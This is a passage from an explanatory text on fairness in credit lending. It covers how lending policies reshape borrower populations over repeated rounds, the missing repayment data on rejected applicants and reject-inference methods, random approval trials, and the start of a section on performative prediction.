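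Valdrighi and colleagues apply the same lending policy again after scores have changed. Suppose a lender with a loss-to-profit ratio of 5 approves someone exactly at its break-even point, a score of 597 on the invented scorecard, so it expects no profit from the first loan. If the borrower repays and gains 75 points, the repayment probability rises from 83% to almost 95%, and the lender expects a profit of 0.67 units on the next loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender refuses the next application and loses nothing more. The chance of a second loan is therefore worth about 0.56 units to the lender when it makes the first decision.

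A lender can benefit from approving people slightly below its break-even point. In the simulations with the TransRisk data, policies that gave little or no weight to fairness did worse for the lender than some fairer policies once scores had changed. When repayment raised a score by 75 points, the fairer policy that first outperformed them lowered the cutoff for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the cutoff for white applicants unchanged.

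The benefit disappeared under a rule closer to demographic parity, which allowed the lender to narrow the gap by refusing more white applicants. As the weight on fairness increased, the cutoff for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. White applicants were 88% of the simulated population, and the lender lost more profit on them than it gained by lending to more Black applicants.

The lender gains only if the borrower is safer to lend to after the first loan. If the extra 75 points only made the borrower's credit file look better, the second loan would break even again.

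A lender that judges its policy by accuracy alone can also appear to do better when borrowers are worse off. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores never rise and fall by 150 points after a default. The lender treats lending to someone who defaults and refusing someone who would repay as equally bad mistakes. Refusing an applicant with a 45% chance of repaying is a mistake 45% of the time. If a fairness rule makes the lender approve this applicant, who then defaults, the applicant's chance of repaying falls to about 6% on the invented scorecard. Refusing the same person would now be a mistake only about 6% of the time, so the lender's decisions can look more accurate after its own loan helped make the borrower worse off.

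## What happens over repeated rounds of lending

Most borrowers apply for credit more than once. By the time they return, earlier decisions have changed their credit files, so the lender applies its policy to a population that the policy helped to shape. The one-step model leaves out these later applications. Over several rounds, a group's average score can rise and then fall, and loans that lose money in the first round can make up the loss by the second.

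In models of repeated lending, the state is the situation at the start of a round, such as the number of people at each score or the share of a group that would repay a loan. The transition is the rule that turns one round's state into the next, depending on who gets a loan and who repays it. A state is an equilibrium if the transition leaves it unchanged. Individual borrowers may still move up and down in equilibrium, as long as their movements cancel out. An equilibrium is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. Some groups never settle into an equilibrium and keep swinging between states.

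### Three rounds by hand

Suppose 1,000 people have scores of 425, 500, 575, 650 or 725, the highest possible score. Repaying a loan raises a person's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and being refused a loan doesn't change it. The repayment probabilities come from the invented scorecard. The lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so it lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, which means those with scores of 650 or more.

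| Score | Repayment probability | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 22% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 50% | 200 | 232 | 232 | 232 |
| 575 | 78% | 300 | 302 | 311 | 320 |
| 650 | 92% | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 725 | 98% | 100 | 466 | 457 | 448 |
| Average score | | 605 | 627.5 | 626.1 | 624.7 |

In the first round, 368 of the 400 borrowers with 650 points repay and rise to 725, while 32 default and drop to 500. Of the 100 people already at 725, 98 repay and 2 drop to 575. The average score rises by 22.5 points, then falls by more than a point in each later round because the remaining borrowers are all at the top of the scale and can only stay there or drop.

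In the model, anyone whose score drops below 650 never gets another loan and so can't raise their score again. The number of borrowers halves about every 34 rounds, and the group eventually reaches an equilibrium where nobody qualifies. In real credit files, most negative entries disappear after seven years, so people can qualify again. A model's assumptions about refused applicants can affect its long-run results as much as its assumptions about borrowers.

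Now suppose the lender also approves people with 575 points. Each has a 78% chance of repaying, just below the break-even point, so the lender expects to lose 30 units on these 300 loans (one unit is what it earns on a repaid loan). But 234 of the new borrowers repay, which raises their scores to 650 and makes them profitable customers.

| | Lending from 650 points | Lending from 575 points |
|---|---|---|
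| Profit in round 1 | 330 | 300 |
| Profit in round 2 | 419 | 560 |
| Profit in round 3 | 411 | 605 |
| Average score after round 3 | 625 | 645 |
| People at 725 after round 3 | 448 | 660 |
| People at 500 or below after round 3 | 232 | 319 |

The lower cutoff leaves more people at the top of the scale and also more at the bottom.

### When a fairer policy also earns the lender more

Valdrighi and colleagues prove when this can happen. Each policy they compare minimises

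(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness,

where λ, the weight on fairness, lies between 0 and 1. In the main version, unfairness is the refusal rate of whichever group the lender refuses more often. The lender chooses a policy using today's population, and Valdrighi and colleagues then judge it on the population it produces. A fairer policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on one of them.

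Some people in the disadvantaged group are exactly at the lender's break-even point. If approving them leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender next time than refusing them would, then every policy with a fairness weight below a certain level is worse than some fairer policy.

A lender that counts only profit and loss on approved loans meets this condition whenever repayment makes a borrower safer. Approving someone at the break-even point ρ* earns nothing now but is worth

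L × (ρ⁺ − ρ*)

in the next round, where L is the loss on a default and ρ⁺ is the repayment probability of someone who has just repaid. For the earlier borrower with a score of 597, this comes to 0.56 units.

In the simulation with the TransRisk data, the case for a fairer policy is stronger when the reward for repaying is larger. The cutoff for Black applicants starts at about 655, and the cutoff for white applicants doesn't change.

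| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights that lose out | Cutoff for Black applicants at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | 550 |

Borrowers are better off here in that the lender refuses fewer of them, but their scores may not rise. Valdrighi and colleagues also update the scores only once and leave later rounds to future work.

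A lender's accuracy can improve because its applicants have become less likely to repay. Once someone has defaulted, refusing them a loan is less likely to count as a mistake. In Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation of the extreme case where scores never rise, Black applicants' average repayment probability fell as the lender's accuracy improved. A lender that instead measured profit on approved loans saw no improvement.

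### Equal opportunity in every round

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes a simulation in which Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google ran the one-step lending problem for many rounds. In each round, the simulation picks an applicant, the bank decides whether to lend, and a repayment or default changes both the applicant's score and their group's average. The researchers compared a profit-maximising bank with one that also had to satisfy equal opportunity. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equal opportunity bank harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while the profit-maximising bank did not.

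The result depends on two assumptions: that a lower score means a lower chance of repaying the next loan, and that the same people keep applying however often they default. If the bank sets a group's cutoff too low, the damage to the group's scores therefore builds up from round to round. The group also receives more loans, so someone who cares about access to credit could judge the simulation differently from someone who cares about scores.

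D'Amour and colleagues also found that equal opportunity in every round doesn't guarantee equal opportunity overall. Suppose a bank approves 40% of reliable applicants in both groups in a cautious first year and 80% in a generous second year. Group A has 100 reliable applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 280 of A's 400 reliable applicants (70%) but 200 of B's 400 (50%).

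A gap in approval rates can also close without helping the borrowers with the lowest scores. In *Systemic Fairness* (2023), which simulates several lenders at once, the gap between groups' true positive rates shrank steadily over the rounds. Borrowers who repaid gained points and borrowers who defaulted lost them, which made reliable applicants easier to recognise in both groups. The gap between high and low scorers widened at the same time.

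### Does a loan make people more reliable?

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, follow two groups all the way to equilibrium. Their state is α, the share of a group that would repay. The lender can't see who these reliable people are and has to infer it from scores. The share changes according to

αₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ) × g₀ + αₜ × g₁,

where g₀ is the chance that an unreliable person becomes reliable by the next round and g₁ is the chance that a reliable person stays reliable. Both depend on how many people the lender approves. In equilibrium, α = g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀).

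Getting a loan might make people more reliable by giving them resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, or less reliable by making them complacent, which they call "lack of motivation". The invented figures below show how each effect changes a group when the lender moves from a strict policy, which approves 50% of reliable people and 10% of unreliable people, to a lenient one, which approves 80% and 30%.

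| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable person stays reliable after approval | 95% | 85% |
| Reliable person stays reliable after refusal | 85% | 95% |
| Unreliable person becomes reliable after approval | 20% | 10% |
| Unreliable person becomes reliable after refusal | 10% | 20% |
| Long-run share of reliable people, strict policy | 52% | 66% |
| Long-run share of reliable people, lenient policy | 65% | 57% |

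If reliable people score alike in both groups, and so do unreliable people, then demographic parity and equal opportunity both lower the cutoff for the group with fewer reliable members. Zhang and colleagues prove that the lower cutoff narrows the long-run gap between the groups under the leg-up effect and widens it under lack of motivation, though the group that was behind stays behind in both cases.

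Gaps can also arise when the groups respond to loans in the same way but their scores differ. If unreliable people in group B have lower scores than unreliable people in group A, the lender can identify them more easily and mistakenly approves fewer of them. Under the leg-up effect, those mistaken approvals help people become reliable, so B falls behind. If repayments earn enough relative to what defaults cost, equal opportunity narrows this gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts A behind instead. If two groups would have reached the same rate without a fairness rule, imposing either rule creates a gap whenever their score distributions differ.

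Changing the cutoff can move the long-run share of reliable people only within a limited range. With the leg-up figures in the table, that range runs from 40% if the lender refuses everyone to 80% if it approves everyone. If another group's range started at 85%, no pair of cutoffs could make the two groups' shares equal. Improving any of the four probabilities directly, for example by supporting people after a refusal, always raises the long-run share.

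Zhang and colleagues also used the TransRisk data to simulate the leg-up case, in which an unreliable borrower is at least as likely to become reliable after getting a loan as after being refused one, even though that borrower will default on the loan. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did, whereas in the one-step simulation demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score. The leg-up assumption explains much of the difference, since in the one-step model the same default lowers the borrower's score by 150 points.

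If repayment helps people and default hurts them, approval makes reliable people more reliable and unreliable people even less reliable. The theorems about narrowing and widening don't cover this mixed case, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small changes can reverse its outcome. Lending is probably a mixed case, since the credit-builder loans in St. Louis helped some borrowers and hurt others. When Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of probabilities on criminal-justice data, the groups kept oscillating in 6% of the mixed cases of this kind, 29% of the lack-of-motivation cases and none of the leg-up cases.

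### Borrowers who invest in their own creditworthiness

In Zhang's model, fixed probabilities determine who becomes reliable. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, let people choose. Becoming reliable costs each person some amount C, and approval is worth w. A person in a given group invests if

w × (TPR − FPR) > C,

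where TPR and FPR are the shares of the group's reliable and unreliable people that the lender approves. What motivates people is the difference between these rates. A lender that approves everyone gives nobody a reason to invest.

Suppose approval is worth $4,000 and the cost of becoming reliable is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000. Scores run from 0 to 100. In group A, reliable people have scores spread evenly above 60 and unreliable people have scores spread evenly below it. In group B the dividing line is 80. The lender must use one cutoff for everyone. It loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, and A is four times as large as B. The model then has three equilibria:

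| Cutoff | Reliable share of A | Reliable share of B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40% | 30% | Yes |
| 67 | 33% | 33% | No |
| 80 | 20% | 40% | Yes |

With a cutoff of 60, the lender classifies everyone in A correctly but also approves a quarter of B's unreliable people. Investing is therefore worth only $3,000 to someone in B, and 30% of B invest. With a cutoff of 80, the lender refuses half of A's reliable people, and investing is worth only $2,000 to someone in A. The equal outcome in the middle is unstable. If the share of A who invest rises slightly above 33%, the lender earns most by lowering the cutoff to 60, which encourages investment in A and discourages it in B.

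History can thus determine which group ends up ahead, even if neither is inherently less able to repay. Raab and Liu make a similar point with a model in which all differences between groups come from unequal starting conditions.

Liu and colleagues also study a version in which applicants have many features instead of one score. When a repayment earns more than a default costs, there are again two stable equilibria, each favouring one group. In lending, a default usually costs more than a repayment earns, and in that case there is no stable equilibrium. The lender suits its rule to the group with fewer reliable people, that group invests more, and the lender switches to suit the other group. The researchers also saw these cycles in simulations with real data.

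Separate rules for each group would solve the problem in the worked example, because the lender could use 60 for A and 80 for B, and 40% of both groups would invest. But real scores don't separate people perfectly, so a separate rule can trap a group that starts with few reliable members, because the most profitable rule for that group alone may reward investment less than a shared rule would. Subsidising the cost of becoming reliable raises the long-run share of reliable people in the disadvantaged group whether or not the score is perfect, though the advantaged group may end up investing less.

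The model fits hiring and college admissions, Liu and colleagues' main examples, better than lending. People may study harder because employers reward a degree, but a borrower who misses payments after losing a job made no comparable choice. Few applicants know their group's approval rates, either. Still, the South African experiment showed that some borrowers do respond to future rewards.

### When refused groups stop applying

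All of these models assume that a lender's decisions don't affect who applies. Palit, Das and colleagues built Eutopia, a simulated lending market, to see what happens when they do. It has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth comes from an American income dataset. The men start $13,200 richer on average.

Each approval temporarily raises the application rate of the borrower's group, but a refusal has no effect on it. Wealthier groups also apply more often. If men's average wealth is 25% above the overall average and women's is 25% below it, men's basic application rate is three times as high. Because of this difference, men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as women's even when the lender approves everyone.

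The lender learns its policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries decisions and adjusts them to increase its total reward over many rounds. Palit and colleagues gave the lender different goals and favoured a learning method that accounts for how the population will respond. The figures below come from that method after 3,000 simulated periods.

| Lender's goal | Share of maximum profit | Final wealth gap | People never given a loan |
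|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 100% | $1,181,000 | not reported |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 99% | $1,087,000 | 24% of men, 21% of women |
| Profit and equal wealth, fixed weight | 65% | $46,500 | 1% of each group |
| Profit and equal wealth, learned weight | 17% | $71,900 | 0% |

Across three versions of the equal opportunity goal, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. The lender soon met the goal by approving reliable men and women at similar rates, and after that the goal no longer affected its decisions. In the version shown in the table, men filed four times as many applications as women and got four times as many loans.

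In Palit and colleagues' main result, a lender that targeted equal wealth kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit. This result used a fixed weight on fairness, which they set by comparing two training runs. When the program adjusted the weight itself, the lender kept about a sixth. The wealth gap between the two groups closed only in relative terms. In dollars, it grew from $13,200 to $46,500, while both groups gained roughly three-quarters of a million dollars per person, over more than 160 loans each.

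The wealth rule behind these gains overstates how much lending helps borrowers, because it assumes that someone who defaults loses nothing. Someone who repays gains 17% of the loan, or $5,100 on a typical $30,000 loan. Even the riskiest people, who default a quarter of the time, gain $3,825 per loan on average, so approving everyone is best for borrowers under this rule. If a default cost a borrower more than about half the loan, the riskiest people would lose on average, and some of those who never got a loan might be better off without one.

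Eutopia therefore can't test whether too much lending harms a group, the concern in the one-step model. Palit and colleagues say their equal opportunity result reproduces that model's delayed harm, but in their result women fall behind because they get too few loans rather than too many. Default risk also stays fixed however rich a borrower becomes, so repaying one loan never makes the next one safer for the lender.

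Palit and colleagues' case for the more sophisticated learning method is weaker than the table suggests. Given the equal wealth goal, a standard algorithm that settled on little more than a score cutoff ended with a gap of about $8,000 and 70% of the maximum profit. It spread loans within each group almost as evenly as the headline policy did. The result also depends on how strongly the population responds. When they doubled the strength of that response in the learned-weight version, the average final gap rose almost fivefold, though some runs still kept it small.

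Real borrowers don't necessarily stop applying. The English high-cost borrowers and the later-arriving immigrants both applied for credit more often but didn't get more of it. If people do stop applying, a lender's record can look fairer than it is. Suppose a lender refuses 40 of a group's 100 reliable applicants, and all 40 stop applying. If the lender approves the remaining 60 next time, its true positive rate is 100%. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, which simulates applicants who opt out, recommends measuring fairness together with how many people continue to apply.

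A lender that learns from its own loans has a related problem, because it sees repayment only from people it approved. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) reports that, in a simulated market with ten possible scores, existing fairness-aware algorithms behaved like an ordinary reward-seeking one and did not reduce unfairness in the whole population. The paper's own method was as fair as a version that had everyone's repayment data, and it earned more.

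### What simulations can establish

No dataset records the same borrowers under different lending policies, because a credit file shows only what followed the lender's actual decision. Palit and colleagues add that testing these policies on real people would mean using rules that researchers expect to harm a group, which would be unethical and incompatible with fair-lending regulations. Zhang, Valdrighi and their colleagues start from the same 2003 distributions of scores and repayment, then set their own rules for how scores change between rounds.

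A simulation can still refute a general claim, because one consistent example is enough to show that equal approval rates don't guarantee equal wealth, or that a fairer policy doesn't always cost the lender money. Simulations can also show which assumptions matter most. *FairSense* (2025) simulates changes to the lender's policy and other features of the market, and finds that both the policy and the lender's costs and profits affect long-term fairness.

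In Zhang's model, whether a fairness rule narrows or widens the gap depends on whether approval makes borrowers more reliable, and simulations can't show whether it does so for real borrowers. Experiments and the chance assignment of applicants to loan officers can provide estimates, but only over short periods and only for borrowers whose loan decisions changed as a result. The St. Louis experiment followed people for 18 months, and the English loan-officer comparison for a year. Neither can show what would happen if a lender kept the same policy for decades.

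## Missing repayment data on rejected applicants

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan, so its records contain repayment outcomes for approved applicants but not for rejected ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail decisions as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if a judge releases the defendant. Labels are the outcomes a model learns from, and they are selective here because earlier decisions determined which of them exist.

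A lender may have no repayment data for most of its applicants. For 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to the American online lender LendingClub. They led to 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. Without any assumption about the other 337,277 applicants, the share of all applicants who would have defaulted could be anywhere from 2.2% to 88.6%.

### How a mistaken refusal protects itself

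Suppose a lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so it needs 80% of borrowers to repay to break even. Suppose also that people with thin files, whose scores are imprecise, repay 88% of the time, but the lender doesn't know this. It makes 20 trial loans to them, and five default. The lender concludes that they repay 75% of the time and stops lending to them. Even with a true repayment rate of 88%, about one in twelve batches of 20 loans would have five or more defaults by chance.

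The next year, the lender receives 1,000 applications:

| Applicants | Number | Lender's estimate of repayment | Actual repayment rate | Decision | New repayment records | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long files | 700 | 90% | 90% | Lend | 700 | 90% |
| Self-employed | 100 | 85% | 72% | Lend | 100 | 72% |
| Thin files | 200 | 75% | 88% | Refuse | 0 | 75% |

The lender was too optimistic about self-employed applicants, so it lent to them, lost money and corrected its estimate. It was also too pessimistic about people with thin files, but that estimate will stay at 75% as long as it refuses them. Each year, 176 people who would have repaid go without a loan, and the lender misses out on 80 units of profit, where one unit is what it earns on a repaid loan. The lender can't find this second mistake by checking its forecasts against its results, because it has no results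 for the people it refused.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this. Two models can make the same predictions for everyone a lender approves but different predictions for a group it refuses. Both then fit the lender's data equally well, so the lender can't tell from the data which is better. Choosing the model that performs best on past loans can therefore lead a lender to keep refusing profitable applicants, however many loans it makes to other people.

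Some of those refusals may be correct. As *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) points out, a lender that never approves people without a credit history can't tell which of them would have repaid. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a group can disappear from the training data in extreme cases.

### When the missing data do no harm

The gap is harmless if approval depended only on information that the model also has, and if the lender approved some people with every kind of file. Approved applicants can then stand in for refused applicants with the same file. In symbols, for a file x,

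P(default | x, approved) = P(default | x).

Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when approval depended only on recorded information. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues note in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) that logistic regression needs no correction in this case.

Loan officers can break this equality by using information that isn't recorded in the data. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. Half have steady jobs and repay 95% of the time, while the other half don't and repay 65% of the time. A loan officer who asks about work approves 45 people from the first half and five from the second. These 50 borrowers repay 92% of the time, so a model trained on them will predict 92% for everyone with that file. If the lender then replaces the officer with the model and approves all 100, only 80% repay, and the lender makes an average profit of zero per loan instead of the 0.6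 units it expected.

*Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) describes loan decisions based on information missing from the data as an omitted-variable problem. The problem can also arise without loan officers. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that loses access to data its previous scorecard used. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring the missing information distorts both the predictions and the tests of their accuracy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when such information influenced decisions. Its exact answers require that approval depended only on recorded information and that every applicant had some chance of approval.

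Automated lenders don't rely on a loan officer's unrecorded knowledge, but they often reject every applicant in some range. Bücker (2026) reports in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that in LendingClub's 2014 data, nobody with a credit score below 662 got a loan, and 66% of the declined applications fell below that line. Predictions for those applicants have to rest on the assumption that the pattern above 662 continues below it. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that standard corrections require every person to have some chance of approval, and describes this requirement as rarely reasonable.

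### Reject inference

Reject inference is the credit industry's term for using refused applicants in building a scorecard, usually by guessing how they would have repaid. Testing these guesses requires lending to people who would normally be refused, which few lenders do. One exception is Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers it had selected in the usual way.

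Kozodoi and colleagues trained scorecards with different methods and tested them on Monedo's random sample. The table's last column gives the share of bad borrowers among the applicants each scorecard would approve, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

| Method | Treatment of refused applicants | Main assumption | Bad borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Leaves them out of the training data | Approved people represent refused people with the same file | 23.9% |
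| Label all as bad | Counts every refusal as a default | The lender never refused anyone who would repay | 31.4% |
| Bureau-score labels | Labels them good or bad by their bureau score | The bureau score is right about them | 25.1% |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them by the risk that a model trained on approved people predicts | That model also works for refused people | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Assigns them a higher default rate within each score band | The lender knows how much higher | 24.0% |
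| Heckman model | Models approval and repayment together | Hidden influences on both follow a specified pattern | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved people who resemble them | No hidden information, and some approvals everywhere | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a selected few of them | The model is right about those few | 22.1% |

Most of the methods did little or no better than ignoring refused applicants. Treating every refusal as a default did much worse. Monedo usually approved 20% to 40% of applicants, so the overall bad rate of 66% implies that roughly a sixth to a quarter of the people it refused would have repaid.

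The best method was Kozodoi and colleagues' own. It first sets aside the refused applicants who differ most from approved ones, because a model is likely to predict their outcomes wrongly, and those who differ least, because they add little information. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants for whom its predictions are most certain. The gain of 1.8 percentage points means 18 fewer bad borrowers per 1,000 loans. In a simulation where the true outcomes were known, the method recovered about a quarter of the loss caused by the missing data. The Heckman model did better only when staff overrode more than about 20% of the scorecard's decisions.

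Another common variant, fuzzy augmentation, enters each rejected applicant twice, once as a good borrower and once as a bad one. An applicant with a predicted repayment chance of 70% counts as 0.7 of a good borrower and 0.3 of a bad one. If the lender refits the same logistic regression, the coefficients don't change, because the added records only repeat the model's own predictions. This may help explain why *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) calls the practical benefit of reject inference questionable.

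That doubt remains in newer work. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, label only refused applicants who resemble other refused applicants or approved borrowers closely enough for a confident guess about repayment. A conference paper on the same method, *Balancing Performance and Inclusion*, tests it on a large real dataset and finds a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and a measure designed for reject inference. Bücker, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that when a lender retrains its model repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall, the share of relevant cases the model identifies, falls sharply.

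Methods that label only the easy cases also leave out the applicants the lender knows least about. They would probably not correct the example's mistake about thin files, because a model that rates those applicants as bad risks would either skip them or label many of them as defaulters. *Reject Inference Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2025) raises the related concern that guessed labels may amplify an existing bias when a protected group makes up a large share of the refused applicants.

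Missing data can mislead a lender even more about how well its scorecard works. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, testing a scorecard on past borrowers gave an estimate that 1.4% of the people it approved would default, when the true figure among new applicants was 21%. To correct this, they draw a random outcome for each rejected applicant, based on the risk an earlier score assigned, and measure the scorecard's accuracy on all applicants. They repeat this many times and average the results. On Monedo's data, this method cut the typical error in estimating AUC, which measures how well a scorecard ranks applicants by risk, from about 12 percentage points to 1.

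Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better evaluation could add up to 5.7 cents of profit per dollar lent, compared with 2.1 cents from better training. These figures combine Monedo's default data with loan sizes and interest rates from American statistics, so they illustrate the size of the gain but don't measure Monedo's profits. The evaluation method also relies on old scores being roughly right. In the thin-file example, it would keep using the 75% repayment estimate.

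### Why the lender's own data can't fill the gap

Some forms of reject inference try to estimate how much hidden information affected approvals. They need a shadow variable, a characteristic that predicts repayment but did not affect approval once the model accounts for everything else, including whether the person would repay. Differences in this characteristic between approved and refused applicants give a clue about whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

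Bücker searched data from a German bank, covering 9,780 applications, 4,000 approvals and 169 defaults, for a characteristic that predicted repayment but did not influence approval. In 2013, he and his colleagues had used the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address. It had no detectable influence on approval, but it barely predicted repayment either, scoring 0.33 on a measure of predictive strength for which 10 is the conventional minimum. Of the bank's 13 characteristics, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, and it was among the strongest influences on approval.

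The variable was too weak to narrow the estimate much. The 2013 estimate implied that the odds of approval were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone with the same file who wouldn't. Bücker's recalculation gives a range from 1.6 to about 630,000, and he doesn't claim the usual 95% reliability even for that range. He also searched 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014 and found no usable variable there either.

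He explains that lenders use whatever predicts repayment. Any characteristic that would make a good shadow variable is therefore probably already in the lender's scorecard, which disqualifies it, and more data of the same kind won't help.

Reweighting also worked poorly at the German bank, which approved 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. One approved applicant had such a low estimated chance of approval that the method counted that person about 300 times. With weights this uneven, the 4,000 approved loans provided only about as much information as 342 equally weighted ones.

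Bücker also examined how a modest amount of hidden information would affect the bank's scorecard. For existing customers, nine of its weights looked statistically reliable in the data on approved borrowers. But if applicants who would repay could be up to 1.65 times as likely to be approved as applicants with the same file who wouldn't, only one of the nine, the weight for the lowest credit bureau class, was still clearly positive or negative.

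### Repayment to other lenders

A refused applicant may get a loan elsewhere, and credit bureau records can show whether the applicant repaid it. The first lender can then use the actual outcome instead of a guess from reject inference. The bureau-score labels that did poorly on Monedo's data are a weaker substitute because they are based on the bureau's prediction, not the person's later payments.

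A lender that uses other lenders' results to estimate how its rejected applicants would have repaid is assuming that those who found a loan elsewhere resemble those who didn't. Suppose 80 of the 200 refused people with thin files find another lender, and 72 of them (90%) repay. The other lender may have picked the safest 80. If only 70% of the remaining 120 would have repaid, the rate for the whole group would be 78%, just below the break-even point.

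Lenders can estimate whether a rejected applicant would have repaid by checking how they repaid a loan from another lender, but that loan may have had different terms. Someone who defaults on an expensive loan might have repaid a cheaper one. Credit files omit interest rates, so the lender that rejected the applicant can't easily adjust for the difference. The method is weakest for people whom every lender refuses, since they leave no repayment record.

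### Lenient and strict loan officers

If a lender assigns applicants to loan officers at random, a lenient officer's extra approvals show how often some of the applicants a strict officer rejects would have repaid. Suppose each officer sees 100 similar applicants. The strict officer approves 60, of whom 6 default, and the lenient officer approves 80, of whom 12 default. The 20 extra loans account for 6 extra defaults, so about 70% of those borrowers repaid.

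Lakkaraju and colleagues use the same kind of variation to compare a model with human decision-makers, in a method they call contraction. The researcher removes from the lenient officer's 80 borrowers the 20 that the model rates riskiest. If four of the remaining 60 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer, who had six defaults among 60 loans.

The calculation about the extra 20 borrowers assumes that the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves. If the two officers prefer different kinds of applicants, the extra defaults can't be attributed to an identifiable group. Both calculations also require applicants to be assigned to officers at random, as they nearly were at the English high-cost lender. Neither calculation provides any information about the 20 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused, and neither can be used for a lender that decides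 automatically, because it has no officers to compare.

### Approving some applicants at random

Approving some applicants at random is the most direct solution. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that a lender should give every kind of applicant some chance of a loan, because a fixed cutoff can't produce the data needed to correct it. If the lender approves 5% of some group at random, each borrower represents 20 applicants. Hidden information can't distort the result, because chance alone decided who got the loans. In *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring*, Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues (2021) likewise conclude that lenders could settle which reject-inference method is best only by lending to people they would normally refuse, and that lenders rarely do this.

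In the thin-file example, the lender could make 100 random loans to the group. If 75% repay, as the lender believes, it loses 25 units. If 88% repay, it earns 40 units and can then earn 80 a year by lending to all 200 applicants, for a total of 360 units from the trial and the four years after it. If these are the only two possibilities, the trial is worth making when the lender thinks there is at least a 7% chance that the repayment rate is 88%. A group that repays 88% of the time would look unprofitable in fewer than 1% of trials this large.

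The trial can also help borrowers by giving people without a credit history a chance to build one. If it goes well, later applicants get the same chance. Women's World Banking (2024), which promotes reject inference as a way to widen access to credit, argues that mistakenly refusing creditworthy people hurts both lenders and applicants.

But if the lender's pessimistic estimate is correct, 25 of the 100 borrowers default. Each of them loses 150 points in the one-step model of score changes, although the average score across all 100 rises by about 19 because the other 75 gain points. The trial's results help the lender and future applicants, but much of the harm falls on the borrowers who default.

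Monedo's experiment shows how large that cost can be. The company lent to 1,967 people chosen randomly from the whole range of applicants, and about 1,300 fell seriously behind, roughly 530 more than if they had defaulted at the rate of its usual customers. If Monedo would normally have approved 30% of the sample, it would have refused about 1,380 of these people, of whom roughly 310 repaid and 1,070 didn't. At that repayment rate, the one-step model implies an average loss of about 100 credit score points per person.

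The case for exploratory loans is therefore much stronger just below the cutoff, or for a group with little data, than at the bottom of the scale. Just below the cutoff, a loan costs the lender little on average and raises the borrower's expected score. If these borrowers repay more often than expected, the lender can lower the cutoff and try the next band down. The lender would soon reach people with thin files, whom it rates at 75%. Smaller loans would further limit losses for both lender and borrower, but they would provide less evidence about how people repay larger ones.

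A lender would also have to repeat such trials periodically, because the economy changes and its own decisions may change who applies and how they repay. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that training only on approved applicants in this setting can push a model towards the wrong goal.

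## Retraining a score on outcomes it has influenced

Lenders retrain their models on how approved borrowers repay. But repayment depends partly on the old model, because the loan prices set using that model helped to cause some of the defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named this problem and gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict.

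### A loop between price and default

Suppose a large group of borrowers look identical to a lender, which sets their interest rate according to the default risk it predicts, θ. Their true default risk is

p(θ) = 0.06 + 0.4θ.

If the lender priced these loans as if they carried no risk, 6% of the borrowers would default. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises the price enough to add 0.4 percentage points to the default rate.

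The lender starts with a forecast default rate of 6%, based on a year when it charged everyone its lowest interest rate. After each round of lending, it replaces the forecast with the default rate it just observed.

| Round | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
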